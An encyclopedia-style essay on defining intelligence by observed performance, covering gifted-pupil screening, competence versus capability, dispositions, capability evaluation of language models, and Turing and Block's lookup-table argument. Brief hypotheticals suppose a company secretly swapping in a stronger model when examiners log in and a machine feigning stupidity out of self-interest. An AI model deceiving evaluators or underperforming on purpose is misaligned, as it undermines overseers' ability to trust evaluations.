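# Demonstrated Intelligence: Defining Intelligence by Observed Performance, and the Limits of Behavioural Tests

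## What demonstrated intelligence means

Demonstrated intelligence is intelligence attributed to a person, an animal or a machine because of what observers have seen it do. The main rival view treats intelligence as a capacity, which a system can have without ever using it. The two views usually lead to the same judgement, since people who can solve hard problems tend to solve some eventually. The judgements differ when a system has an ability but has had no occasion to show it, and when a system has succeeded without having the ability.

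The strict form of the demonstrated view requires repeated success, including when the task is deliberately changed, and a record of that success that others can check and challenge. It has no single author and combines ideas that different people hold separately in software testing, the measurement of human abilities and research on evaluating artificial intelligence (AI).

Many American school districts run special programmes for children they classify as gifted, usually on an IQ test. In one large urban district, children took that test mainly because a parent or teacher had referred them. In 2005 the district began giving every second-grader a standardised test of reasoning with symbols and shapes, and sent the high scorers for free IQ testing. The share of pupils classified as gifted rose from 3.3 percent to 5.5 percent with no change in the standard, while comparable districts reported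 no significant change, according to the US National Bureau of Economic Research digest *Who Gets into Gifted and Talented Education Programs?* Among pupils who were poor or still learning English, the share who took an IQ test rose from 13 percent to 24 percent, and the share classified as gifted tripled (Card, Chyn and Giuliano, 2026, *Disadvantaged Students in Gifted Programs*). Card and Giuliano (2016), in *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students*, take the rise as evidence that referral misses many qualified children.

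The earlier year groups almost certainly included children who would have passed but never sat the test. On the capacity view, those children were gifted all along, but on the demonstrated view, nobody could credit them with anything because they had no record. The district found its hidden talent by testing for it, which supports the demonstrated view, harsh as it sounds.

England tried the opposite in 2020, when the government cancelled the GCSE and A level examinations, usually taken at about 16 and 18, because of the pandemic. Schools instead submitted the grade they believed each pupil would have achieved. Stratton, Zanini and Noden found in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* that these grades were about half a grade higher on average than examination grades from the previous two years. Some of the gap is probably generosity, which earlier studies of teachers'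 predictions had also found. But some of it may not be error, because nerves, last-minute revision and the luck of the questions all affect an examination result, and a teacher who has watched a pupil for two years may not take them into account.

The same question arises for machines and their equipment. A language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it, normally runs inside a harness, which is software that supplies prompts, memory, tools and retries. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls such software "scaffolding" and gives the example of a calculator app. Suppose a model fails at long multiplication until an engineer connects the calculator. Whether the ability was missing before then or present but not yet shown depends on what counts as part of the system. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell,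 Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, including built-in tools. They concede that this awkwardly makes the intelligence attributed to a model depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

### Performance, competence, capability and potential

Performance is what a system does on a given occasion, under given conditions. Competence is the underlying knowledge or ability that performance expresses, well or badly. The distinction comes from linguistics. Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) used "competence" for a speaker's knowledge of a language and "performance" for the use of the language in concrete situations. Ordinary speech is full of false starts, broken rules and changes of plan. In Chomsky's account, the linguist has to infer from this speech the system of rules that the speaker has mastered, and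 does so by imagining an ideal speaker who is unaffected by memory limits, distraction and slips.

Chomsky's example sentences show how far competence and performance can diverge. "I called up the man who wrote the book that you told me about" is easy. Moving "up" to the end gives "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up", which people avoid. A sentence that begins "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out" is harder still. Chomsky claimed that the awkward sentences are grammatical, because the rules of English assign them a meaning just as they do for the easy ones. People avoid them largely because of the limits of memory, along with style and intonation. He called the easy sentences more "acceptable", and treated acceptability as a matter of performance and grammaticality as a matter of competence. A researcher who counted only the sentences that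 speakers produce would therefore underrate what they know. Asking speakers what they know would not settle the question either, since on Chomsky's account people can be wrong about their own competence.

A system's capability is what it would reliably succeed at under stated conditions, whether or not it has done so yet. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, reports a similar definition from Harding and Sharadin, for whom a model has a capability if, in appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". The conditions matter a good deal, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, want evaluators to specify which version of a system they tested and in what operational context, meaning its settings, tools and compute budget.

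Potential is a wider term that covers any ability not yet shown, including what further prompting, tools, time or training would bring out. A child who would pass the IQ test today if someone offered it has a capability that nobody has seen, while one who would pass only after a year of good teaching has potential but not yet the capability.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. It records how a system performs on those tasks, and any further claim about the system is an inference.

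### The three conditions

Strictly defined, demonstrated intelligence is observed success that recurs, holds under counterfactual intervention, and rests on a record that others can check and challenge.

Consistency means that the system succeeds again on the same kind of task, which rules out luck. Burnell and colleagues point out that an AI system can give very different results when it attempts the same task several times, particularly if the task has many steps.

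A counterfactual intervention is a deliberate change to one feature of a task, made to test whether the system's answer changes as it should. The system should give the new correct answer if the change alters it, and otherwise keep its original answer. This condition rules out success from the wrong source, such as a remembered answer or an accidental clue in the wording. The tester must actually make the change, because a claim that the system would have handled a different question counts as demonstrated only after the system has been tested on one.

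Repetition cannot do this work, and Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, supply the reason. Classical test theory, the oldest of the statistical models they discuss, treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus random error ε:

φ = θ + ε

The errors average out to zero, so repeated testing closes in on θ. For AI systems Jo and Wilson add a further term, s(x), for the wording x of the question:

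φ = θ + s(x) + ε

Rewording a question shifts an AI system's results systematically, and most benchmarks include only one wording of each question. The systematic effect of that wording, s(x), stays in the score even if a tester runs the benchmark a thousand times, and the tester has to change the wording to detect it.

A record is accountable if other people can check the result and dispute it. This condition rules out claims that rest on faulty marking, selective reporting or the word of an interested party. Burnell and colleagues ask for an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. The grades awarded in England in 2020 lacked this kind of accountability. In her *Letter to Heads of centre*, Collier (2020), as head of the examinations regulator Ofqual, explained that schools could appeal over errors of process but that pupils could not challenge their teachers' judgement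 of the grade, because nobody was better placed to make it. No examination had taken place, so there were no scripts for a second examiner to read.

### Why define intelligence this way

A definition of intelligence can be more or less satisfactory, but it can't be true or false as a measurement can. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, takes this point from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who applied it to any exact replacement for a vague everyday concept. Carnap judged such replacements by their similarity to the everyday concept, exactness, fruitfulness for science and simplicity, and Chen treats testability as one sign of fruitfulness. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact but would fail on similarity. The demonstrated definition does well on exactness and testability, because two people who disagree about a machine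 can agree on a trial and run it. It is weakest on similarity, because people ordinarily accept that a child can be gifted without anyone having noticed.

A definition based on observed performance also applies to any kind of system. In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) wants a definition to be operational, falsifiable and equally applicable to humans, machines and natural systems. Observed output is almost the only thing they all share.

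Defining intelligence by performance also doesn't require a theory of inner workings, which hardly exists for AI. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework tries to grade progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full breadth of human abilities. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the framework defines AGI by capabilities instead of processes because there is so little theory of how AI works. Google DeepMind allowed that a better understanding of mechanisms might one day change the definition.

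Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023) state the view most bluntly in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*. They borrow software engineering's distinction between white-box testing, where the engineer can inspect every intermediate step inside a program, and black-box testing, where the engineer supplies inputs and looks only at the outputs. They propose judging whether a system is intelligent strictly by its responses to inputs. This is meant to block the objection that a machine does not think as humans do, which they consider as irrelevant as a zoologist's account of swimming is to the motion of a submarine. They share the intention of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, but think that conversational skill alone shows too little. They do not count skill of any one kind as intelligence, since a look-up table can return the best output every time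 if the possible inputs are few enough.

Besides skill, Sritriratanarak and Garcia require learning, knowledge and reasoning, which they combine in a weighted formula. One term measures how closely the system's internal model of the world matches the real world, with a perfect match scoring 1. Another measures how close the system's chosen actions bring the world to the system's goal, divided by the time it took to choose them. The remaining terms measure improvement with experience. The first term conflicts with the proposal's own black-box principle of judging a system only by its inputs and outputs, because an internal model is neither. Sritriratanarak and Garcia admit that they have not described how to measure the terms, and they conclude that an absolute test of intelligence is probably impossible, though tests relative to the observer's own intelligence may be feasible. The black-box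 principle does not depend on the formula, and the strict demonstrated definition keeps only the principle.

### Definition, evidence and reliance

What intelligence is, what counts as evidence of it, and what justifies relying on a system are different questions. Chomsky separated definition from evidence, holding that the observed use of language may be evidence about competence but is not the subject matter of linguistics. Someone who thinks the same of intelligence could accept consistency, counterfactual intervention and accountability as excellent standards of evidence and still deny that they define intelligence. Jo and Wilson likewise insist that a benchmark score is an inference about capability, which depends on a theory of what being capable means. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) goes further and favours inferring a profile of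 underlying abilities from behaviour, then using it to predict results on tasks the model has not seen. The demonstrated view merges definition and evidence by holding that to have intelligence is to have produced the evidence for it. This makes the definition testable, but those who define intelligence as a capacity will reject the merger.

Reliance depends on the setting and the stakes as well as on ability. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks, and argue that tests of cognitive ability are no substitute for trying a system on the work it will have to do. The English regulator made a similar distinction between qualifications. Most school pupils in 2020 were to get calculated grades, but Collier wrote that qualifications that signal occupational competence or have health and safety implications would in general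 still require an assessment. A trainee electrician may be as able as a history pupil, but a wrong guess about the electrician's ability could do more harm.

### Two systems with the same score

Suppose two systems each score 90 on a published test of 100 arithmetic questions. One question says that a shop sells pens at three for £2 and asks for the price of twelve. The first system looks up its answers in a table of the published questions, and ten of the table's answers are wrong. The second calculates its answers and gets ten wrong. For the pens, it works out how many sets of three the customer wants and multiplies by £2. If both took the same test again, the first would score 90 and the second about 90.

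A model from educational testing that Jo and Wilson describe shows why the score cannot distinguish the two systems. A test-taker who has the required skills answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. A test-taker who lacks them answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a successful guess, which includes success by a shortcut. The system with the rule has an s of 0.1 and the system with the table has a g of 0.9, so both have an expected score of 90.

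Suppose a tester rewords the questions, changing the shop to a market stall and the pens to pencils but keeping the numbers the same. The right answer is still £8, and the system with the rule still scores about 90. The table's score falls sharply because it has no matching entries. The tester could also keep the wording and change twelve pens to fifteen. The rule then gives the right answer, £10, while a table that accepts near matches still returns £8.

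On Ng's definition, a system that memorises can be intelligent so long as its outputs fit the concept in question, so using a table does not in itself disqualify the first system. Whether it counts as intelligent depends on which concept the tester picks. The table does as well as the rule on the hundred published questions but fails on prices in general. *Just aware enough* allows that some task environments are so constrained that nobody need ask about underlying abilities. A shopkeeper whose customers only ever asked the published questions could rely on the table as much as on the rule, but the difference would matter once a customer asked about something else, such as pencils.

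## Intelligence as a capacity that may go unused

A mathematician keeps her ability to prove theorems while she is asleep or on holiday, even if she proves nothing in that time. People who define intelligence as a capacity think that she likewise has intelligence whether or not she is using it.

Philosophers call a property of this kind a disposition, and define it by what a thing would do in certain circumstances. The usual example is a fragile glass, which would break if someone struck it but may sit in a cupboard for fifty years without breaking. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, treat intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully. They assume this more than they argue for it, but they do point out that a student who is good at mathematics could solve some problems she has never seen, as well as those she has already solved. They also think intelligence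 is better defined as a disposition than as a mechanism, because two people with very different brains may be equally good at a task.

### Ryle's inference tickets

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle used dispositions to explain much of the vocabulary of the mind. According to EBSCO's summary, *The Concept of Mind by Gilbert Ryle*, calling a sleeping man a French speaker is a hypothetical statement that other people can verify under certain conditions, rather than another fact about him like his grey eyes or blue suit.

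Ryle compared such statements to tickets that entitle the holder to make certain inferences. In an example reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, "John knows French" entitles a listener to infer that John understands what he reads in *Le Monde*, or that he is getting his message across when he telephones in French. The listener can keep the ticket even if John responds badly when he is asleep, drunk or in a panic, or mistranslates a highly technical treatise. Ryle expected only that John would "ordinarily cope pretty well" with most everyday tasks in French. He admitted that this was vague but thought it no less useful for that reason.

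Ryle treats intelligence as a disposition, which extends to an open-ended list of things a person has not done yet but does not require a hidden quantity inside the head that is responsible for them. When a stone breaks a brittle glass, the brittleness is not a second event inside the glass that helps the stone break it. Similarly, people often know that a wire conducts electricity or that a sugar cube is soluble without having discovered anything hidden in either. If a theorist insists on a hidden process, Ryle's answer is that the theorist has inferred it from the same behaviour that already justified everyone's predictions.

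### Masks, mimics and finks

The simplest definition of a disposition is a conditional. In the version Barack and Jaegle discuss, a system S has the disposition to give response R to stimulus C if and only if S would give R if it underwent C. For the glass, C is a blow and R is breaking. Philosophers have found counterexamples in both directions, and these correspond closely to the ways a test can mislead.

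A mask stops a disposition from showing but leaves it in place. A fragile glass packed in fluff survives a blow that would otherwise have broken it, but it is still fragile. A mimic produces the response without the disposition. The philosopher David Lewis imagined a Hater of Styrofoam who destroys a styrofoam cup whenever anybody strikes it. The cup breaks when struck, but it is not fragile.

If a candidate cannot read the language of a mathematics exam, the language masks her ability, and she may fail despite having it. A candidate who saw the answers the night before can get full marks by mimicking the ability, as the table of published answers did when it scored 90 on the arithmetic test. Masks therefore weaken only the inference from failure to a lack of ability, and mimics weaken only the inference from success to ability. The three conditions for demonstrated intelligence guard mainly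 against mimics, by making it hard for a system to get credit it does not deserve. They help much less when some feature of the test hides a system's ability.

The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device, now called a fink, that makes a live wire go dead whenever someone connects it to a battery. The wire can conduct electricity until it is tested. A reverse fink makes a dead wire live when it is connected. An AI company that secretly switched to a stronger model whenever an examiner logged in would be using something like a reverse fink, and the examiner could repeat the test many times without noticing.

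One proposed repair is to require that the wire keep some further property for long enough to respond. Martin objected that this property has to be very general to cover every case, and that it then turns out to be the disposition to conduct electricity, which is what the definition was supposed to explain. Barack and Jaegle make the weaker claim that if a system has a disposition, then some conditional of this form is true of it. They evaluate the conditional for the system as it actually is, and since actual wires have no finks attached, the counterexamples do not apply. This may answer the philosophical objection, but an examiner does not know in advance whether there is a fink. To find out which conditionals are true of a thing, Barack and Jaegle recommend putting it in many different contexts and seeing how it responds.

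Barack and Jaegle also argue that intelligence is a property of an agent in a context, which may include tools, language and other agents. A battery, a wire and a socket can together have a disposition to light any bulb someone screws in, though no one or two of them has that disposition without the rest. Barack and Jaegle think the same holds for people, animals and AI systems, whose success at particular tasks drops sharply when they lose the surroundings they have adapted to.

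It is hard to tell a missing part from a mask or a fink. Barack and Jaegle mention a person who is disposed to stay awake after drinking coffee but who won't stay awake in air with too little oxygen. They count the lack of oxygen as a fink, so they ascribe the disposition to the person. If we reason as we did about the battery, we could equally call oxygen a missing part and ascribe the disposition to the person plus the air. We faced the same choice with the language model and its calculator, and it seems to be partly a matter of convenience.

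### A model that would succeed if it "tried"

The masks and mimics that philosophers describe have common counterparts in the testing of language models. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin work out in detail what it means for a model to succeed reliably when it "tries".

Harding and Sharadin arrive at that condition by rejecting simpler definitions of a capability. A single success is not enough. They imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every next word at random. With enough luck, UNIFORM could produce any answer that any model has ever given, yet it has very few capabilities. Nor does a failure show that a model lacks a capability, because the same model may succeed with a different prompt. Harding and Sharadin suspect that most researchers therefore take a model to be capable of a task if it reliably succeeds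 under some set of conditions.

Their objection to this idea is that reliable success can still be a coincidence. In their running example, Kevin is supposed to be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries, and he labels every vase in the test correctly. He may have seen these vases before and memorised the labels. Or he may be sorting the vases by condition, and the forgeries happen to be the ones in bad condition. A language model can also give the right answer by coincidence. If a user tells it to answer 57 to whatever comes next and then asks for 23 + 34, it answers correctly without adding anything.

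Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. A model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which, whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task, the output is reliably correct. "Trying" is their shorthand for the part about explanation, and they do not mean that the model has a will. They offer a test for it with two parts:

- If the tester makes a change that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, the model's output changes.
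- If the tester makes a change that does not matter, such as asking for "the sum of 23 and 34", the output stays the same.

The model told to answer 57 fails the first part. A model told to give a random number between 50 and 60 would fail the second, even if it happened to answer 57. A wrong output can still count as an attempt. For example, a model whose sums always come out one too low is trying to add and failing. It answers 56 to 23 + 34 in either wording, and 57 to 24 + 34.

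The account also depends on what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the trained mathematical function at its core, which takes in a sequence of word fragments and scores every fragment that could come next. The background conditions are everything around that function, including the program that cuts text into fragments, the rule for choosing a fragment from the scores, the prompt, and any filter on the output. An evaluator runs many questions under one fixed set of these conditions, then does the same with other sets, and success under any one set is enough. Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary between model and conditions as largely a convention, and suggest that whatever stays the same in every evaluation of a model may as well count as part of it.

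When a company sells a model as a product, it fixes most of the conditions, and customers can vary only what they type. Harding and Sharadin use this to separate a general ability from an ability in a particular deployment. A perfect filter that blocked every harmful output would leave the model's general ability to produce such output intact but remove the deployed system's ability, much as the fluff protects the glass. A system can also have the specific ability without the general one, as the shopkeeper's table of answers does.

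#### One odd prompt

Suppose a model fails at long division with ninety-nine prompts but succeeds with the hundredth, which describes it as a Victorian railway clerk. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the model can do long division, however odd the prompt, if this prompt lets it solve a wide range of divisions and it passes the test for trying. It would not qualify if the prompt worked for only one division or contained the answers. Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing models using the prompt that works best for each, since identical prompts may hold some models back more than others. A model might also have the general ability but lack it in a particular product if no customer would ever type the prompt it needs.

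These verdicts seem right, but a prompt that sets out every step of long division is harder to judge. The model follows the steps, its answers change with the digits, and it ignores irrelevant wording. It therefore passes, although much of what it needed was in the prompt. The account does not distinguish a prompt that reveals an ability from one that supplies it. An evaluator can avoid the problem by claiming only that the model can divide when given the method.

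Success under one set of conditions is enough to show that a model has a capability, but failure under many sets does not rule the capability out, because the model might have succeeded under another. Harding and Sharadin's protocol has the evaluator try several sets and conclude that the model is unable if there is no set in which it succeeds. Failure on every set tried does not strictly support that conclusion, which also covers untried sets. This is partly why researchers run experiments on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its best performance.

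The protocol also excludes every answer that was not an attempt. A model that tried only 10 of 1,000 questions and got all 10 right would have a perfect record based on very little evidence, and Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions from such a narrow range. In an extreme case, developers might train a model so thoroughly that it never tries to write hate speech, whatever the prompt. Perhaps it would still succeed if it tried, but it seems natural to think that the training has removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin consider an amendment requiring that some action practically available to the model would bring about the result. They suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out, which makes the model's abilities depend partly on its likely behaviour.

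### Formal and operational definitions

Computer scientists and psychologists have tried to make the idea of an intelligent capacity exact enough to measure. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went furthest in the direction of mathematics. They began from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

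Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward that the agent receives next.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
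- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent would collect in the environment on average.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Σ adds up the weighted rewards, and the total, Υ(π), is the agent's universal intelligence.

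An environment whose shortest description is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Simple environments therefore dominate the total. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure, since it earns high rewards in one complex environment and almost nothing elsewhere. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would score higher.

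The measure is behavioural, because it places no limits on how the agent works inside. It still measures a capacity, and Legg and Hutter make clear that one success proves little. They describe a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?", handing over the note for every "yes". By the thirteenth note, any sensible player has learned to say "yes". Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes" to that note. A player unable to spot the pattern might say "no" and live, but would not be more intelligent than one who had spotted it.

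A tester could observe only the rewards that an agent collected in a limited number of environments over a limited time, and would have to extrapolate the rest of the sum. Even V is an average over possible histories, most of which never take place, and no computer can calculate K exactly. Legg and Hutter accept this and present the formula as a definition, to be approximated later by practical tests. The choice of reference computer adds further uncertainty. Changing it alters K by no more than a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for any reasonable choice. But each bit doubles or halves an environment's weight, so a shift of ten bits could make an environment count about a thousand times more or less, and two testers with different reference computers might rank the same agents differently.

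François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skills, and that the skills themselves are a poor guide to it. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) quotes his phrase "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". He measures this efficiency relative to what was built into the system, how much experience it has had, and how far it has to generalise. For example, two programs might play a card game equally well, one after fifty practice games and the other after fifty million. If they started with the same built-in knowledge, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, but a match between them would not show the difference.

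To apply the definition, an evaluator needs to know a system's final skill and the training that led to it. The evaluator then has to extrapolate from the learning already observed to how quickly the system would learn other tasks in the same range. Harding and Sharadin point out that the training data of many commercial language models is private, so an outsider cannot judge how much experience went into a skill. Chollet's own ARC puzzles reduce the problem by using tasks that are meant to be unfamiliar.

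The psychologists Gignac and Szodorai object that learning is only one part of intelligence. They define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" using perception and thought. Their definition for artificial systems is the same, except that computation replaces perception and thought. They want to measure intelligence with a standardised task that is new to whoever takes it and has answers that experts agree on.

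The word "maximal" separates what people can do from what they usually do. Gignac and Szodorai report a correlation of only about 0.45 between intelligence and people's typical engagement in intellectual activity, so many able people do not use their ability much. The word "novel" separates intelligence from achievement and expertise. A typical adult can repeat about seven digits after hearing them, but two students in a study Gignac and Szodorai describe reached 68 and 82 after about 250 hours of practice. In another study, training people to remember digits did not improve their memory for letters. The long digit spans were real and repeatable, but they were evidence of expertise rather than better general memory.

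On this definition, the tester observes a score on a new task and infers the person's maximum from it. The score sets a lower limit on what the person can do, since tiredness or boredom can only have reduced it. If the task was not really new, the score may be too high. A task is no longer new at the second sitting, so a tester who wants evidence of consistency needs different tasks that are equally hard. In 2024 Gignac and Szodorai judged that AI systems had shown achievement and perhaps expertise, but that the evidence of intelligence was much weaker because developers often trained the systems on the content of the tests. That judgement applied to the systems of the time, and a newer system would need its own check for overlap between its training data and the test.

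The "Levels of AGI" framework (Morris et al., 2023) falls between these capacity definitions and the demonstrated one. It judges capabilities rather than processes, and potential rather than deployment. A system that can do the required tasks counts even if nobody uses it, since laws, social attitudes and safety concerns may keep an able system off the market. But the framework still calls for a demonstration that the system can do the tasks, so "potential" here includes ability that has not been used in the world but excludes ability that has never appeared in a test.

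### Evidence and the thing itself

Critics of a purely demonstrated definition can say that it confuses intelligence with the evidence for it. If an engineer copies a model's files to a second computer and tests only the original, the definition, read literally, makes the original intelligent but not the copy, even though both would give the same answers to the same questions under the same settings. It also implies that the sleeping mathematician became intelligent on the day she first proved something in front of a witness, although only her record changed that day.

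Legg and Hutter make a similar point about random sequences. Mathematicians define an infinite sequence as random if it contains no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so people run many statistical tests instead. A sequence may pass them all and still contain a pattern they missed. The tests are useful, but we don't have to define randomness as passing them.

A defender of the performance view might answer that intelligence is more like punctuality than fragility, since a man who has never had an appointment is not yet punctual, however well he would keep one. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle has an imagined objector argue that a man can tend to be on time for a rendezvous only if he has been on time for particular ones, and Ryle grants that the argument establishes something. Words such as "reliable" and "experienced" do seem to need a record, but "intelligent"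 does not, at least in ordinary speech, as the unnoticed gifted children show. The capacity view is therefore the more convincing account of what the word means.

The stronger reply, that nobody can check a claim about a capacity that has never shown itself, is true of only some claims. To find out whether the sleeping mathematician can prove a theorem, someone can wake her and give her one. The American school district found its overlooked gifted pupils by testing every child. Other claims cannot be checked, such as the claim that a man who died young would have been a great composer, or that some prompt would make a model solve a problem when the person making the claim cannot produce the prompt.

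Even then, the capacity may have existed. A glass that melted before anyone struck it was probably fragile, and people are confident of this because they have broken similar glasses. This kind of inference is weaker for minds, which differ from one another more than glasses do. So when people cannot check for an ability, they have good reason to withhold credit for it, but not to conclude that it did not exist. This supports the demonstrated definition more as a rule about what people may claim than as an account of what intelligence is.

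### "Would" in the demonstrated definition

The defender can reasonably answer the example of the copied files by saying that a test record belongs to the model and covers every copy, just as a crash test of one car covers others of the same design. But this answer accepts that an untested copy would do what the tested one did, which is a claim about behaviour that nobody has observed.

The condition of counterfactual intervention depends on the same word. Suppose a tester makes forty changes to the questions about the price of pens, and the system gets all forty right. If the definition covered only those forty changes, the system's owner could satisfy it by adding forty rows to the table of answers, and the condition would only have made the benchmark longer. The condition excludes the table only if the forty changes stand for others that the tester could have chosen. Accepting that a system's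 success holds under intervention therefore means accepting a claim about questions that nobody has asked it. The tester supports that claim by making enough changes and choosing ones that the system's owner cannot foresee.

Harding and Sharadin's test for "trying" is nearly the same as the intervention condition, but the condition also requires the new answer to be correct, which they treat as a separate question. The strict demonstrated definition thus amounts to defining intelligence as a disposition and adding a rule that nobody may ascribe it without having sampled the behaviour it produces.

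The two views still differ over which conditions count. A capacity theorist may count success under the best conditions anyone could find, while the demonstrated definition covers only the test conditions and a modest range around them. The views also differ in how they treat knowledge of a system's inner workings. Suppose an engineer finds what looks like a working procedure for addition inside a model that nobody has asked to add. Harding and Sharadin could accept this as some evidence that the model can add, whereas under the demonstrated definition it would be a good reason to test the model on addition.

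## Whether behaviour is enough to show intelligence

Under the demonstrated definition, a system's inner workings are at most a reason to test it. Some philosophers object that a machine could behave exactly like an intelligent person without being intelligent. The debate has centred on a test Alan Turing proposed in 1950 and an imaginary machine that would pass it.

### Turing's replacement for "Can machines think?"

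In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one that an experiment could answer. He chose not to define the words in the original question. If their meaning depended on common usage, he wrote, the answer would have to come from an opinion poll, which he thought absurd.

The experiment in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* adapts a guessing game in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and has to say which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the place of one of the players. In the version that became standard, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell them apart.

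Turing did not think one conversation would be enough. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) quotes a 1952 BBC interview in which Turing said that a jury should judge many times and sometimes meet a real man, so that it could not just answer "machine" every time. He also predicted that an average interrogator would one day have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

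Turing did not think that a machine had to pass his test to count as thinking. A man pretending to be a machine would soon give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might likewise think in a way that no judge would mistake for a person's. Failing the test would therefore prove little, but Turing thought this worry would not matter if a machine could pass.

### From behaviour to disposition to capacity

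In 1981 the American philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that no amount of the right behaviour is enough to make something intelligent. He used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than having more of it than someone else. He first improved the behavioural definition so that his argument would apply to the best version of it.

The crudest behavioural definition counts a machine as intelligent if it passes a Turing test it is actually given. This makes the test infallible by definition, so nobody could ask whether a machine that passed was really intelligent, or whether one that failed only had a loose wire. Block therefore replaced passing with a disposition to pass, which allows a single success or failure to be an accident.

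The improved definition still relies on the judge. Some judges might recognise an intelligent machine by its mechanical style and wrongly mark it down. Others are easy to fool, as the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum discovered with ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist. ELIZA responded to the highest-ranked key word in what a person typed. It ranked "father" above "everybody", so it might answer "My father is afraid of everybody" by asking what else came to mind when the person thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

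Block removed the judge by supposing, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply without already assuming what intelligence is. Intelligence is then the disposition to reply sensibly to any remarks, including those no judge would think of making.

This version runs into the usual objections to behaviourism, the view that mental states are nothing more than tendencies to behave in certain ways. A paralysed person may be able to think but have no tendency to reply to anything. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined perfect actors who feel pain but never show it, and an intelligent machine might act stupid because it believed this was in its interest. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach made the more general point that the behaviour a mental state leads to depends on a person's other mental states. For example, someone who wants an ice cream will take the cone only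 if she believes it is ice cream.

Block's final revision replaced the disposition with a capacity. The conditional for a disposition mentions only an input and an output, while the one for a capacity adds an internal state: if input i occurs and the system is in state s, it gives output o. The state s can include working muscles or a wish to answer. The paralysed thinker would reply sensibly if her muscles worked, and the machine that acts stupid would do so if it wanted to, so both have the capacity. It seems impossible for something without intelligence to pretend perfectly to have it, because the pretence would take intelligence. Block concluded that the usual objections fail against this version, which he called the neo-Turing Test conception of intelligence.

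### A table of every conversation

He then described a machine that has the capacity but, he argued, no intelligence. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, because English has a finite number of words.
2. A large enough team could in principle list every such conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. Block suggested that the team write the replies his Aunt Bertha would give.
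3. A machine could store the list, find a conversation that begins with whatever the judge has typed, and print the next line. It would then have the capacity to reply sensibly to anything.
4. This machine has, in Block's phrase, "the intelligence of a toaster".
5. Therefore the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

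Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had sketched the same objection in 1956. Shieber quotes their remark that a machine with "a suitable dictionary" of responses would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without thinking in the usual sense.

The table would be very large. Suppose the judge can choose from 1,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, and the team writes one reply to each. There would be 1,000 branches after the judge's first remark, 1,000 × 1,000 = 10^6 after the second, and 1,000^20 = 10^60 after the twentieth, roughly a thousand times the number of atoms in the sun. After 27 turns there would be 10^81 branches, more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

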